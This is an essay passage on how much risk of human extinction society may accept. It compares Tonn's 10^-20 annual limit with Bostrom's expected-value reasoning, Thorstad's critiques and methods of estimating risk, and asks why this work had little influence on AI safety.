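Morgan's second scenario, climate change, unfolds slowly. He criticises the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, for presenting warming as a steady progression and neglecting sudden shifts. His main example is permafrost, frozen ground that releases methane and carbon dioxide as it thaws. These gases trap more heat, which thaws more ground. He also cites Lovelock's forecast that billions of people would die before the end of the century and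 that a few breeding pairs would survive in the Arctic.

Humanity would not be extinct if a few breeding pairs survived. Morgan accepts that some remnant might survive on a poisoned and overheated planet, but says the question of extinction would become moot once civilisation was destroyed. The question would still matter a great deal for Tonn's limit, since a remnant might recover. Morgan's subtitle is more careful, referring to the destruction of civilisation and only the "possible" extinction of the human race.

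### Where is AI?

Climate change appears in four of the scenarios, more than any other danger. The abstracts of the editorial and eleven of the papers do not mention artificial intelligence. Yet a year earlier, people at the Oxford conference on catastrophic risk had rated superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons the most likely causes of extinction.

Machines do appear in Morgan's paper, as the automated systems that warn of a nuclear attack. He credits people who distrusted false alarms with preventing a war. The omission is partly due to method, since Goux-Baudiment's rule against radical breaks would exclude a machine more intelligent than people even if she thought one likely. Carpenter and Bishop were more willing to include new technology, but chose engineered organisms.

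In *A literary human extinction scenario*, Tonn and Tonn (2009) summarise the oldest story in the issue, Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), in which a plague rather than a new technology destroys humanity. They compare the novel with contemporary futures studies and use it to introduce the longer history of apocalyptic writing.

### What do people believe?

Tonn (2009), in *Beliefs about human extinction*, reports a web survey of almost 600 people. Forty-five per cent believed that humans will become extinct at some time. Many of these thought it could happen within 500 to 1,000 years, while others put it 5,000 or more years away.

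Believing in eventual extinction is compatible with almost any level of risk, since humanity would eventually die out even at a risk of 10^-20 a year. The dates are more informative. If the annual risk is constant, someone who expects humanity to last about 1,000 more years implicitly assumes a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the same rate as in the Stern Review. An expected 5,000 years implies 1 in 5,000, which is still 2 × 10^16 times Tonn's limit.

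The answers probably come from the same survey that found a median of ten years for what people mean by "the future". Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad (2006), in *Cognitive representations of the future*, report that the survey had 572 respondents from 24 countries. Many who expected extinction placed it at least fifty times further off than what people ordinarily meant by the future. The respondents volunteered for a web survey about the future, so they are unlikely to represent the public.

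Tonn used logistic regression to estimate how each characteristic changed the odds that a respondent expected extinction when the others stayed the same. The odds were higher for secular people than for Protestants. They were also higher for older people and for those who thought humans have little control over their future. The last result is discouraging for anyone who wants society to adopt a risk limit, because people who see no way to control the risk have little reason to set one.

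People who thought more about the future, and could better imagine possible futures, were more likely to expect extinction. Imagination may help them notice real dangers. But psychologists have long known that people judge an event more likely when they can easily picture it. If that explains the result, a good extinction scenario might raise its readers' estimates without giving them any evidence.

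### Did anyone use the limit?

The abstracts of the editorial and the eleven papers do not mention 10^-20 or any other acceptable probability of extinction. Timing is unlikely to be the reason, because article numbers in Tonn's 2018 reference list suggest that the publisher had the paper on acceptable risk by January 2009 and received the special issue's papers that July.

A more likely reason is that the scenarios describe how extinction might happen but don't include its probability, so there was nothing to compare with a limit. Tonn later looked for ways to connect scenarios to probabilities. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, observed that researchers and commissions had called the risk of extinction high without using a rigorous method to estimate it. One method they evaluated was to give people extinction scenarios as anchors, or reference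 points, before asking for a probability. Another was the Bayesian network, in which the probability of each event depends on which earlier events have occurred. This suits a chain of disasters better, but someone still has to supply a probability for every link.

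## What should society do if the risk is above the limit?

To use a risk limit, a society needs an estimate of the risk and a decision about what to do if the estimate exceeds the limit. Tonn and Dorian Stiefel compared ways of estimating the risk of human extinction in a 2013 paper, and their 2014 paper deals with how much effort a society should make to reduce it.

### Seven ways to estimate the risk

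Tonn and Stiefel evaluated four traditional methods and three they considered innovative.

| Method | What the assessor does |
|---|---|
| Simple elicitation | Reflects on everything relevant and gives one probability |
| Whole-evidence Bayesian | Divides the risk into separate threats, then estimates how likely each one is and how likely it would be to cause extinction |
| Evidential reasoning | Judges how far each piece of evidence supports survival and how far it supports extinction, then combines the judgements |
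| Bayesian network | Maps the events that could lead to extinction and gives each a probability that depends on the events before it |
| Influence modelling | Scans for current trends and models how they affect one another |
| Scenario anchoring | Imagines extinction scenarios and estimates what share of all possible futures they represent |
| Possible-worlds modelling | Uses heavy computation to explore a large number of possible futures |

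Tonn and Stiefel judged the methods on nine criteria. Two concern the effort required of the people who supply the probabilities and of whoever runs the exercise. Three others are whether a method can represent extinction itself, whether it can use scientific estimates of the events that contribute to extinction, and how transparent its inputs and outputs are. Another three are how acceptable the method is to academics, how useful it is to policymakers, and how easy it is to explain to everyone else. The last is accuracy "in other contexts", because nobody would be alive to confirm a correct forecast of human extinction.

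They recommended combining the methods. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, endorse most of their recommendations, and their own ratings show why no single method is enough. Beard and colleagues rate individual opinion high for accessibility but very low for its handling of uncertainty, and Bayesian networks high for handling uncertainty but low for accessibility. Of the sources they reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on somebody's opinion without direct reference to models, data or analytical arguments. Nobody had yet used a Bayesian network to study existential risk directly.

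Combining methods doesn't settle what to do when they disagree. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic. Both come from the same simple model, but they differ by more than seven orders of magnitude. Suppose two methods put the annual risk of extinction at 10^-3 and 10^-10. Their ordinary average is 5 × 10^-4, but their geometric mean, which averages the exponents, is about 3 × 10^-7. If a society's limit were one in a million, the ordinary average would be above it and the geometric mean below it. Both are far above Tonn's limit of 10^-20, so the choice of average makes no difference under that limit.

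### When the evidence gives a range

Evidential reasoning gives a range of probabilities when the evidence is too weak to support a single figure. In an example from Beard and colleagues, evidence of how well humans adapt to environmental change might support a 30% probability that we survive the next 1,000 years and a 10% probability that we do not. The other 60% stays uncommitted because the evidence does not favour either outcome. The lower probability of extinction is then 10%, and the upper probability is 70%, which includes the uncommitted 60%.

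Assessors then need a rule for combining pieces of evidence. The best known comes from the statistician Arthur Dempster, whose 1967 paper on upper and lower probabilities Tonn cited in 2018. As an illustration, suppose that evidence about nuclear arsenals supports extinction by 20% and survival by 10%. Dempster's rule multiplies each judgement from one piece of evidence by each judgement from the other, discards the contradictory pairs (7% of the total here) and rescales the rest:

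lower probability = 0.21 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 23%

upper probability = 1 - (0.30 ÷ 0.93) ≈ 68%

The range has narrowed from 10–70% to 23–68%. But the rule works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Someone who accidentally counted the evidence about adaptability twice would reduce the upper probability from 70% to 52% without any new evidence.

By the same arithmetic, it would be hard to demonstrate that humanity is within Tonn's limit. That limit, 10^-20 a year, adds up to 10^-17 over 1,000 years. If each piece of evidence gave 30% support to survival and none to extinction, it would multiply the upper probability of extinction by 0.7. It would take 110 independent pieces of evidence to bring that probability below 10^-17.

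### From doing nothing to a war footing

Tonn had earlier proposed that society make more effort to reduce the risk when it is above a limit and less when it is below. In 2014 Tonn and Stiefel replaced this choice with six levels of action. They range from Level I, where society does nothing, to Level VI, where it moves to an extreme war footing and organises its economies around reducing the risk of extinction. At a level in between, society might fund research or ban certain technologies while most of life goes on as usual.

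Tonn and Stiefel assessed these actions against several patterns of lower and upper probabilities over 1,000 years. The pattern matters because very different risks can add up to the same chance of extinction. A constant risk of 1 in 10,000 a year gives a 9.5% chance over the millennium, and so does a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year that disappears after a century. People would need precautions they could keep up indefinitely against the constant risk, but the temporary one might justify an emergency effort for a hundred years.

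They also looked at the actions from three perspectives on obligations to future generations, which they call no regrets, fairness and maintaining options. The perspectives are most likely to disagree when the lower probability is below the limit and the upper probability is above it. Suppose the limit is 10^-20 a year and estimates of the annual risk range from 10^-21 to 1 in 10,000. Over 1,000 years, the risk would be between 10^-18 and 9.5%. These numbers and the responses that follow are illustrations, not Tonn and Stiefel's own.

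Acting on the upper figure is fairer to later generations, who did not agree to the risk and get little of the benefit. It seems wrong to make them bear the consequences of our ignorance too. The upper figure is 10^16 times the limit, which suggests a response close to Level VI. But the response should also be fair to the people who have to carry it out. Knudsen, Ahlqvist and Taylor, in *Defining future generations*, give the example of a Finnish government that is short of money and has a constitutional duty to safeguard future citizens, and might cut welfare or development aid to do so. If the range stayed wide for 1,000 years, about 33 generations in a row would live in a war economy to protect descendants who would also be living in one.

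The principle of maintaining options favours avoiding anything irreversible. Extinction is the clearest case, so doing nothing would be hard to defend. A long war economy would also take away options, by using up resources and leaving people little freedom to decide how to live. A middle level of response seems best from this perspective. It would combine research to narrow the range with precautions that a later generation could undo, such as a moratorium on a dangerous experiment.

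In climate policy, "no regrets" usually describes measures that would be worth taking even if the danger turned out to be small, which would include better disease surveillance but not a war footing. Decision theorists use "regret" differently, for the difference between the result of a choice and the best result that was available, and one of their rules is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If society adopts a programme that halves the annual risk and the true risk is at the lower figure, it will regret nearly the whole cost. If the true risk is at the upper figure, the programme would cut the risk over 1,000 years from 9.5% to 4.9%, and a society that decided against it would regret losing 4.6% of the value of its future, minus the money it saved. By this rule, society should go ahead if the future is worth more than about 43 times the cost of the programme.

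Both versions of "no regrets" compare costs with benefits, so a society could follow either without deciding what risk is acceptable. This makes it odd to combine the perspective with a fixed limit.

"No regrets" also replaces Unfinished Business, one of the three duties in Tonn's 2009 paper. The two ideas overlap, since dying out with humanity's great projects incomplete would be regrettable. But they are not obviously the same obligation, because Unfinished Business concerns something that extinction would destroy, while "no regrets" is a way of judging decisions that could apply just as well to buying house insurance. The change suits a paper about how hard to work at reducing a risk rather than how much risk to accept.

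### Can a strict limit guide a graded response?

A limit of 10^-20 is little help in choosing among six levels of response. Annual risks of one in a billion and one in 100 both far exceed it, yet hardly anyone would want the same response to both. To choose one, a society needs to know how large the risk might be, how uncertain the estimate is and when the danger is greatest. Tonn and Stiefel's patterns can include all of this, but then it is not clear what the limit adds.

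Another difficulty is that the response changes the risk. Beard and colleagues generally assume that published estimates describe "business as usual", with people reducing risks about as much as they did at the time of the estimate. If a society moved to Level V whenever the risk exceeded the limit and returned to Level I whenever it fell below, it would end the effort that had lowered the risk, and the risk would rise again. It would be better to estimate the risk separately for each level of action and choose the lowest level that keeps the risk within the limit. This would work with a limit of, say, one in a million a year, if some level of effort could achieve that. With a limit of 10^-20, probably no level would qualify, and a society that took the limit literally would have to stay at Level VI permanently.

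### Institutions and perpetual obligations

Tonn's later work focuses more on who should look after future generations. According to its title, the 2018 paper covers philosophical, institutional and decision-making frameworks for meeting obligations to them. In it, Tonn cites the 2009 paper on acceptable risk and both papers written with Stiefel, so he still thought the limit relevant, though he may no longer have defended the figure of 10^-20.

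The 2018 references also include a 2011 article in which Tonn considered whether it is ever justifiable to intervene in countries with unsustainable energy policies. Any society on a war footing against extinction would face this question, because a country that refused to take part could keep the risk high for everyone. Setting a numerical limit would not settle it, because people who all agreed that the risk was too high could still disagree about who may force whom to reduce it.

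In the 2021 book, Tonn argues for assessing all existential risks together instead of treating climate change, pandemics and other dangers separately. This is sound advice for anyone with a limit on total risk, since ten dangers just below the limit would add up to almost ten times the limit. He also wants long-term policymaking to be a permanent part of society, and to take precedence over everyday policymaking "in times of great peril". Somebody would still have to decide when the peril is great enough, and the publisher's summary of the book gives no probability for that threshold.

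Chapters on policymaking tools and on "anticipatory institutions and perpetual organizations" follow the chapter on twelve "perpetual obligations". Deriving a risk limit from the number of future lives requires assuming when humanity will end, but a perpetual obligation doesn't, because it applies to each generation in turn.

Knudsen and colleagues point out that *Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 United Nations report, mentions future generations 36 times and proposes a special envoy for them, although neither policy documents nor academic work clearly defines how far into the future the term extends. An envoy could start work without settling that question. But a perpetual obligation is harder to enforce than a limit, because without some measure of success, a government can claim to be meeting the obligation while the risk rises.

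### No number for doctors

The 2025 article by Tonn and Tonn contains no numerical limit and does not cite the 2009 paper that proposed one, although it cites the extinction scenario Tonn wrote with MacGregor that year. It mentions four obligations: to prevent human extinction, to leave sustainable societies and systems of production, to protect the essential nature of being human, and to maintain options. Of the three duties from 2009, only maintaining options appears in the list by name. In a 2025 interview with the AMA Journal of Ethics, Tonn said the article's main point was that current generations have obligations to future ones.

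The readership probably explains some of this, since Tonn and Tonn were writing a few pages for doctors. They also had a reason to avoid abstract numbers, because they wanted to make extinction "more understandable and concrete", and a doctor treating one patient at a time is easier to picture than a probability of 10^-20. They say that thinking about the world more than a few years ahead strains people's imagination and makes them anxious, and that people may fear having to give up income for strangers in the remote future.

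The actions they recommend are modest, far closer to Level I than to Level VI on the 2014 scale. Medical schools might include human extinction in their ethics courses, and training programmes for futurists might teach the comparison with doctors. Futurists could alert doctors and policymakers to the long-term consequences of falling fertility. Medicine can address some of these with treatments such as egg freezing and in vitro fertilisation.

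## How does a risk limit differ from expected-value reasoning at Oxford?

While Tonn was working out how much risk of extinction a society may accept, Nick Bostrom at Oxford was arguing that society should make the risk as small as it can. Bostrom's argument uses expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Someone who reasons this way compares the expected values of the options and doesn't need to set a limit on risk.

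### A millionth of a percentage point

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts from the kind of utilitarianism that aims for the greatest total wellbeing, including that of people who may never be born. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains ours, has about 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10^10 people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom concludes that safety still matters far more than developing technology quickly, and he tells utilitarians to "Minimize existential risk!" Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the lives that extinction would. By his calculation, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

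About ten years later, in his paper on existential risk as a global priority, Bostrom shows that the argument works even if nobody ever leaves the Earth. If a billion people live here at any one time for another billion years, and each lives for 100 years, the number of future lives is

10^9 × 10^9 ÷ 10^2 = 10^16

A millionth of a percentage point is 10^-8, so cutting the risk by that much saves, on average,

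10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

or a hundred million. Kent had estimated the number of future lives in the same way and got ten times as many, because he assumed a larger population.

Bostrom also considers an estimate that a future in which most minds run on computers could contain 10^52 lives of ordinary length. He gives this estimate only a 1% chance of being correct and asks what it would be worth to cut the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10^-20, which is the size of Tonn's limit. Bostrom values the cut at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20, though his own figures give 10^30. Either value would justify enormous effort to remove a risk small enough for Tonn to accept, so expected-value reasoning can be stricter than even a very strict limit.

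Bostrom's practical rule is "maxipok", which means maximising the probability of an OK outcome, one without an existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people who want to help humanity as a whole, and grants that there are other moral ends. He distinguishes it from "maximin", which means choosing the action with the best worst case. Bostrom argues that because extinction is possible whatever we do, maximin would require us all to act as if it were coming and enjoy the time left.

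Bostrom does not rely on utilitarianism alone. He suggests that we may have duties as custodians of what our ancestors left us, and he quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project. This is close to Tonn's criterion of Unfinished Business. Bostrom also argues that we may be confused about what is valuable and should therefore preserve our ability to find out and act on it, which resembles Tonn's criterion of Maintaining Options. Bostrom treats these ideas as further reasons to reduce extinction risk, whereas Tonn uses them to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

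### The price of stopping an asteroid

In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), Jason Matheny estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing an asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction. Matheny, who was at the Johns Hopkins school of public health rather than Oxford, argued that preventing an unlikely extinction could still have a high expected value because it would save the value of all future human lives.

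The cost per life saved depends heavily on whether we count future lives. Suppose, using round numbers that are not Matheny's, that an asteroid has a 1 in 10 million chance of wiping out humanity in the next century, and that a $20 billion programme would halve that chance. The programme would then reduce the risk by 5 × 10^-8. If we count only the eight billion people alive now, it would save 400 lives on average, at $50 million each. If we count Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, it would save 500 million on average, at $40 each.

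Newberry's report for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, builds directly on Matheny's work. The Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill estimated that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids, in the 1980s and 1990s, cost 14 cents for each life they could be expected to save. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, compares this with a charity evaluator's estimate that saving a life from malaria with bed nets costs about $5,000.

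### Choosing between projects

*The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (Baum, 2015) lists Tonn, Bostrom and Matheny among those who argue that people should confront such threats for the sake of the far future. The three share that concern, but a risk limit and an expected value are useful for different decisions.

Suppose a project would cut the annual risk of extinction from 10^-3 to 10^-4. Under a limit of 10^-20, the risk is unacceptable both before the project, at 10^17 times the limit, and after it, at 10^16 times. The limit alone gives no reason to prefer this project to one that cuts the risk by a thousandth as much.

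We can compare them using expected value if we know how long the reduction lasts. If it is permanent, humanity can expect to survive for about 10,000 years instead of 1,000, which means 9 × 10^11 additional lives at 10^8 births a year. If it lasts for only one year, the gain is about 0.9 years of survival, or 90 million lives. A government could divide either figure by the cost of the project and compare the result with other uses of the money.

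A risk limit can also lead a government to spend money in the wrong place. For example, a government might be able to afford only one of two programmes. The first would cut the annual risk of extinction from nuclear war from 10^-3 to 9 × 10^-4, and the second would eliminate a 10^-6 risk from a physics experiment. If the government wanted to bring as many dangers as possible within the limit, it would choose the second, although the first would reduce risk by a hundred times as much.

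Tonn does not have to accept that way of counting. Tonn and Stiefel had separate levels of action for when the risk exceeds the limit, and a society could try to get as close to the limit as possible. But a society that did this when it was 10^17 times over the limit would, in effect, be following maxipok.

### How much risk can a benefit justify?

The two approaches differ most sharply when somebody wants to do something useful but dangerous. Suppose an action brings benefits worth b lives and has a probability p of destroying N lives. Its expected value is positive if b is greater than p × N, so the highest acceptable risk is

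p = b ÷ N

The acceptable risk rises in proportion to the benefit. It also depends on whom we count among the N:

| Benefit of the action | Counting 8 billion living people | Counting 10^16 future lives | Counting a 1% chance of 10^52 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lives | 1 in 8 million | 10^-13 | 10^-47 |
| A million lives | 1 in 8,000 | 10^-10 | 10^-44 |
| A billion lives | 1 in 8 | 10^-7 | 10^-41 |

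With a fixed limit, every row would have the same figure. Kent's method falls between the two approaches. In terms of the formula, he fixed b at five millionths of a life a year, the expected deaths under an existing safety rule, and divided it by the world's population. His limit is therefore based on expected deaths, but it does not rise when an experiment offers greater benefits.

Tonn's proposed limits don't rise with the benefit either, because they are based on duties to later generations, and the living can't cancel those duties by pointing to their own gains.

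In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people should build superintelligent AI, considering only the interests of those alive now, and finds that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". He compares the decision to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. As a rough illustration of his reasoning, take someone who can expect to live another 40 years, or another 400 if superintelligence succeeds and transforms medicine. If that person cares only about expected years of life, they should accept up to a 90% chance that superintelligence kills everybody immediately.

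The mathematician Olle Häggström points out that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends launching at once in some cases, even if the chance of doom is 95%. Häggström finds the paper's exclusive focus on living people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. When introducing the paper online, Bostrom explained that he had planned to analyse the impersonal view too but left it out to keep the paper from growing even longer, so he has not retracted the earlier argument. In 2003 he already wrote that a utilitarian who cares only about existing people should value speed as well as safety, since those people might die of old age before the benefits arrive.

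Still, the same philosopher, using much the same method, has argued both that one percentage point of risk outweighs 10 million years of delay and that a large chance of catastrophe may be acceptable. He reaches different conclusions almost entirely because he counts different people. Tonn's duties rule out the second conclusion because they are owed to the people that argument doesn't count.

### Does a higher risk make prevention more valuable?

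In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad challenges the seemingly obvious view that preventing extinction is worth more when extinction is more likely. He does so while accepting the utilitarian assumptions that lead others to value prevention so highly.

His simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

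v(1 - r) ÷ r

At an extinction risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries like the present one, compared with almost a thousand at a risk of 0.1%.

Now suppose we cut the risk in this century alone by a fraction f. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Humanity gets v ÷ r if it survives, made up of the present century's value and the expected value of all later ones. The gain is therefore

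(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

Halving this century's extinction risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, there is more danger to remove but less of a future to save, because something else will probably destroy humanity soon afterwards. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth no more than one extra century.

If Bostrom's population of a billion faces an extinction risk of 20% a century, cutting this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves about 50 lives on average, compared with the hundred million he calculated.

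Thorstad says Bostrom's claim is misleading rather than false. Bostrom's figure makes sense as a change in the total risk over the billion years. But for humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to be below about two in a million. Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, often put the current risk at around 15% to 20% a century. A seemingly tiny reduction in total risk therefore requires an enormous reduction in the risk in each century, including centuries over which nobody alive now has much control.

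Reducing one risk is also worth less when others remain. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie modelled a $250 billion investment in biosecurity that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. On their most favourable assumptions, the investment cost 12.5 cents per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20% a century, the cost on the same assumptions rises to $50, because many of the people saved from disease would be lost to other dangers.

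### Keeping the risk low afterwards

*High risk, low reward* also considers reducing the risk in every future century by the same fraction. If the risk starts at 20% a century, a permanent 10% cut is worth only five-ninths of a century, and a 90% cut is worth 45 centuries. The value becomes astronomical only if the risk falls almost to zero and stays there.

Many people who worry about extinction think humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", in which we have the power to destroy ourselves but not yet the wisdom to avoid it. The next table assumes a risk of 20% a century until this period ends. It shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like the present one. The first three rows are Thorstad's, and the last applies the same formula to Tonn's limit of 10^-20 a year.

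| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |
| 10^-18 (Tonn's limit) | 1.6 × 10^16 | 2.7 × 10^15 | 3.6 × 10^11 |

Reducing the risk of extinction today is worth an astronomical amount only if later generations keep the risk extremely low. Bostrom's argument for acting now therefore depends on them doing so. A permanent limit would require this of them, and Tonn says they are obliged to do it.

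However, this does not support Tonn's limit of 10^-20 a year. If humanity stays on an Earth that is habitable for another billion years, a limit of 10^-11 a year would already give it a 99% chance of surviving that long. Tonn's lower limit could raise that chance by at most one percentage point.

It is uncertain whether the risk will fall that far. Bostrom argues that a technologically mature civilisation would be safer because it could have self-sustaining colonies in space, would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and would have superintelligent advice. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend more on safety. In Aschenbrenner's economic model, this can eventually drive the risk towards zero.

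Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for a time of perils but doubts that it succeeds. The model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the people most worried about extinction mainly fear new technology. It also assumes that society divides its resources optimally between consumption and safety, although each country would rather let others pay for global safety. Uniting countries into a single actor would help, but not enough. A state with 5% of the world's people would have twenty times as many people to protect if it governed everybody, so its reason to prevent extinction would be at most twenty times stronger. Thorstad does not discuss the argument that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by managing other risks, because that argument raises too many questions for one paper.

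### What if survivors never recover?

Expected-value arguments for concentrating on extinction often start from Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild and their descendants might flourish for a billion years.

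In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), later revised as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Alexandrie and Eden accept Parfit's concern for future lives but question whether the population would recover after a disaster. It does recover in Thomas Malthus's model, in which scarce natural resources limit population. Each survivor has more land, so people have more children until the land is full again. But if social norms decide how many children people want, a population cut in half may stay half as large as it would have been. In a standard economic model of modern fertility, a large loss can even lead to a proportionally greater loss later.

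Suppose a war destroys half the world's people and half its factories, farms and machines. Each survivor has as much equipment as before, so wages don't change and people have no economic reason to have larger families. The war then permanently halves the population. If the future would have contained 10^16 lives, the war prevents 5 × 10^15 of them, so a 2% chance of such a war is as bad as a 1% chance of extinction.

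A limit on the risk of human extinction would not cover this war, since it leaves four billion survivors. The war is also a problem for people who put preventing extinction first. Alexandrie and Eden assume that governments already spend money where it saves the most living people, and ask where someone who also values future lives should spend more. The answer depends on the share of all future lives that would be lost in a disaster, divided by the share of living people who would die. For extinction, the ratio is 100% to 100%, or 1. If half the population dies and humanity never recovers, the ratio is 50% to 50%, which is also 1, so an extra dollar does equal good spent against either disaster. If humanity recovers and loses only 1% of its future lives, the ratio falls to 0.02.

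Maxipok has a related weakness. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical choice about whether to form a strong world government. The government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian controls would permanently make civilisation 5% less valuable. If a free future has a value of 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Under maxipok, forming the government is still the better choice, because only the chance of avoiding catastrophe counts.

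A limit on extinction risk would also favour permanent authoritarian rule with zero extinction risk over an alternative with a 1% risk, because 1% is far too high and zero is acceptable. Tonn could reject that conclusion because permanent authoritarian rule would violate the duty to maintain options. But he would then have to weigh one duty against another, and the limit would not help him do that.

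### The case for a ceiling, and the case for trading

The best argument for a ceiling on risk is that people who maximise expected value have to accept gambles that almost nobody thinks they should take. *Beyond Existential Risk* offers a choice between two options. The first is a guaranteed future in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely on a healthy Earth. The second is a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. Few people would take the gamble, yet its expected value is higher if the better future is more than a thousand times as good. Over a billion years, the happy Earth would contain about 10^18 lives, and Bostrom's future of computer minds could contain 10^34 times as many.

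One way to rule out the gamble is to suppose that there is an upper limit to how good any future can be, so that more lives eventually add almost nothing. But this would also weaken the argument that the number of future lives makes tiny reductions in risk so valuable. A person who believes in a right not to be endangered can refuse the gamble without deciding how good the future might be.

That right does not require a forecast of how many people will live. Kristian Skagen Ekeli accepts that we know little about what future people will want, because we can't predict science and technology. But we can be fairly sure that they will have the same basic physical needs as we do. Ekeli argues that we can therefore be responsible for avoidable damage to the resources that meet those needs, and that imposing some risks on future people is wrong unless a stronger reason justifies it. Basic needs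 are a much firmer basis for a duty than an estimate of future lives that ranges from 10^16 to 10^52. A fixed ceiling is also harder for interested parties to manipulate. People who want to run a dangerous project will usually estimate its benefits themselves, and under the formula b ÷ N, a high enough estimate could justify any risk.

The case for trade-offs is strongest where resources are scarce. Humanity already exceeds Tonn's limit many times over, and money spent on one danger is not available for another. A duty to reduce every risk to 10^-20 gives a finance minister no guidance on where to start or when to stop. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can provide this guidance without counting distant generations. For example, if a country of 300 million people spends up to $10 million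 to prevent one death, it should pay up to $30 billion to reduce by 1 in 100,000 the chance of a disaster that would kill all of them. They think voters would accept such a policy and that it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one.

Voters seem unlikely to support policies on behalf of the distant future. Baum cites a study in which people discounted lives saved a hundred years from now by 8% a year. At that rate, one life saved today is worth about 2,200 saved in a century. Baum agrees that the far future matters, but recommends starting with measures that also help people now, such as better public health, and leaving measures that require great sacrifice until later.

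Governments could combine the approaches by using a ceiling to decide which new dangers anyone may create, and expected value to decide how to reduce existing ones. HSE does something similar when it refuses risks above its ceiling and requires companies to keep reducing those below it. The combination fails when a safety measure is itself dangerous. A system for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it, and Thorstad reports that Ord therefore thinks developing the technology would be a mistake. Suppose, contrary to Ord's view, that such a system removed an annual risk of 10^-9 and added one of 10^-12. A ceiling of 10^-20 on new risks would forbid the system, leaving present and future people in about a thousand times as much danger from asteroids as they would face with it. Fairness to future generations seems unlikely to require that.

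## Why did this work have little influence on AI safety?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. People in the field now argue about how large a risk of extinction a company may impose on everyone else. Tonn gave a numerical answer to a general form of that question in 2009, but the best-known recent proposals start from the atomic bomb or nuclear power stations. One possible reason is that few people knew of the 2009 work, which can be roughly tested by looking at citations.

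### Who cites it?

Bostrom's paper on existential risk as a global priority cites neither Tonn's paper on acceptable risk nor anything from the special issue. In a footnote, Bostrom calls scholarly treatments of existential risk, or even of human extinction, rare and gives four examples: his own 2002 paper on existential risks, John Leslie's book *The End of the World* (1996), Matheny's paper on reducing the risk of extinction, and a 2009 book by Willard Wells about how long humanity will survive. Wells's book is as recent as Tonn's paper, so the paper's date doesn't explain its omission.

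Bostrom may not have known of this work. He last consulted the web pages he cites in March and early April 2011, which suggests that he had mostly settled his sources by then. Three months later Seth Baum, whom Bostrom thanks for comments, included Tonn's paper and twelve pieces from the special issue in a public list of 115 works. In the introduction to *Bibliography*, Baum (2011) complains that people often underestimate how much others have written on global catastrophic risk, by which he means events that would significantly harm or end civilisation worldwide. He blames this on the literature being scattered across "often-disconnected places".

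Tonn wrote or co-wrote 11 of the works on Baum's list, and Bostrom 13. *Futures* published 20 of the works on the list, and no other journal published more than four. Baum mostly left out studies of a single danger, which excludes much of the early writing on AI. Even so, anyone who used the list as a guide in 2011 would have thought futures studies was a main branch of the subject.

In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) trace thinking about human extinction from Lord Byron and Mary Shelley to about 2020. They describe H. G. Wells's part in founding futures studies, and they call their own field "existential risk studies" partly to match its name. But they mention Tonn in only one of their 142 endnotes, as a "see also" for the 2013 paper with Stiefel on estimating the risk, and they do not mention the special issue. Beard knew some of Tonn's work, having led the 2020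 evaluation that endorsed most of Tonn and Stiefel's recommendations.

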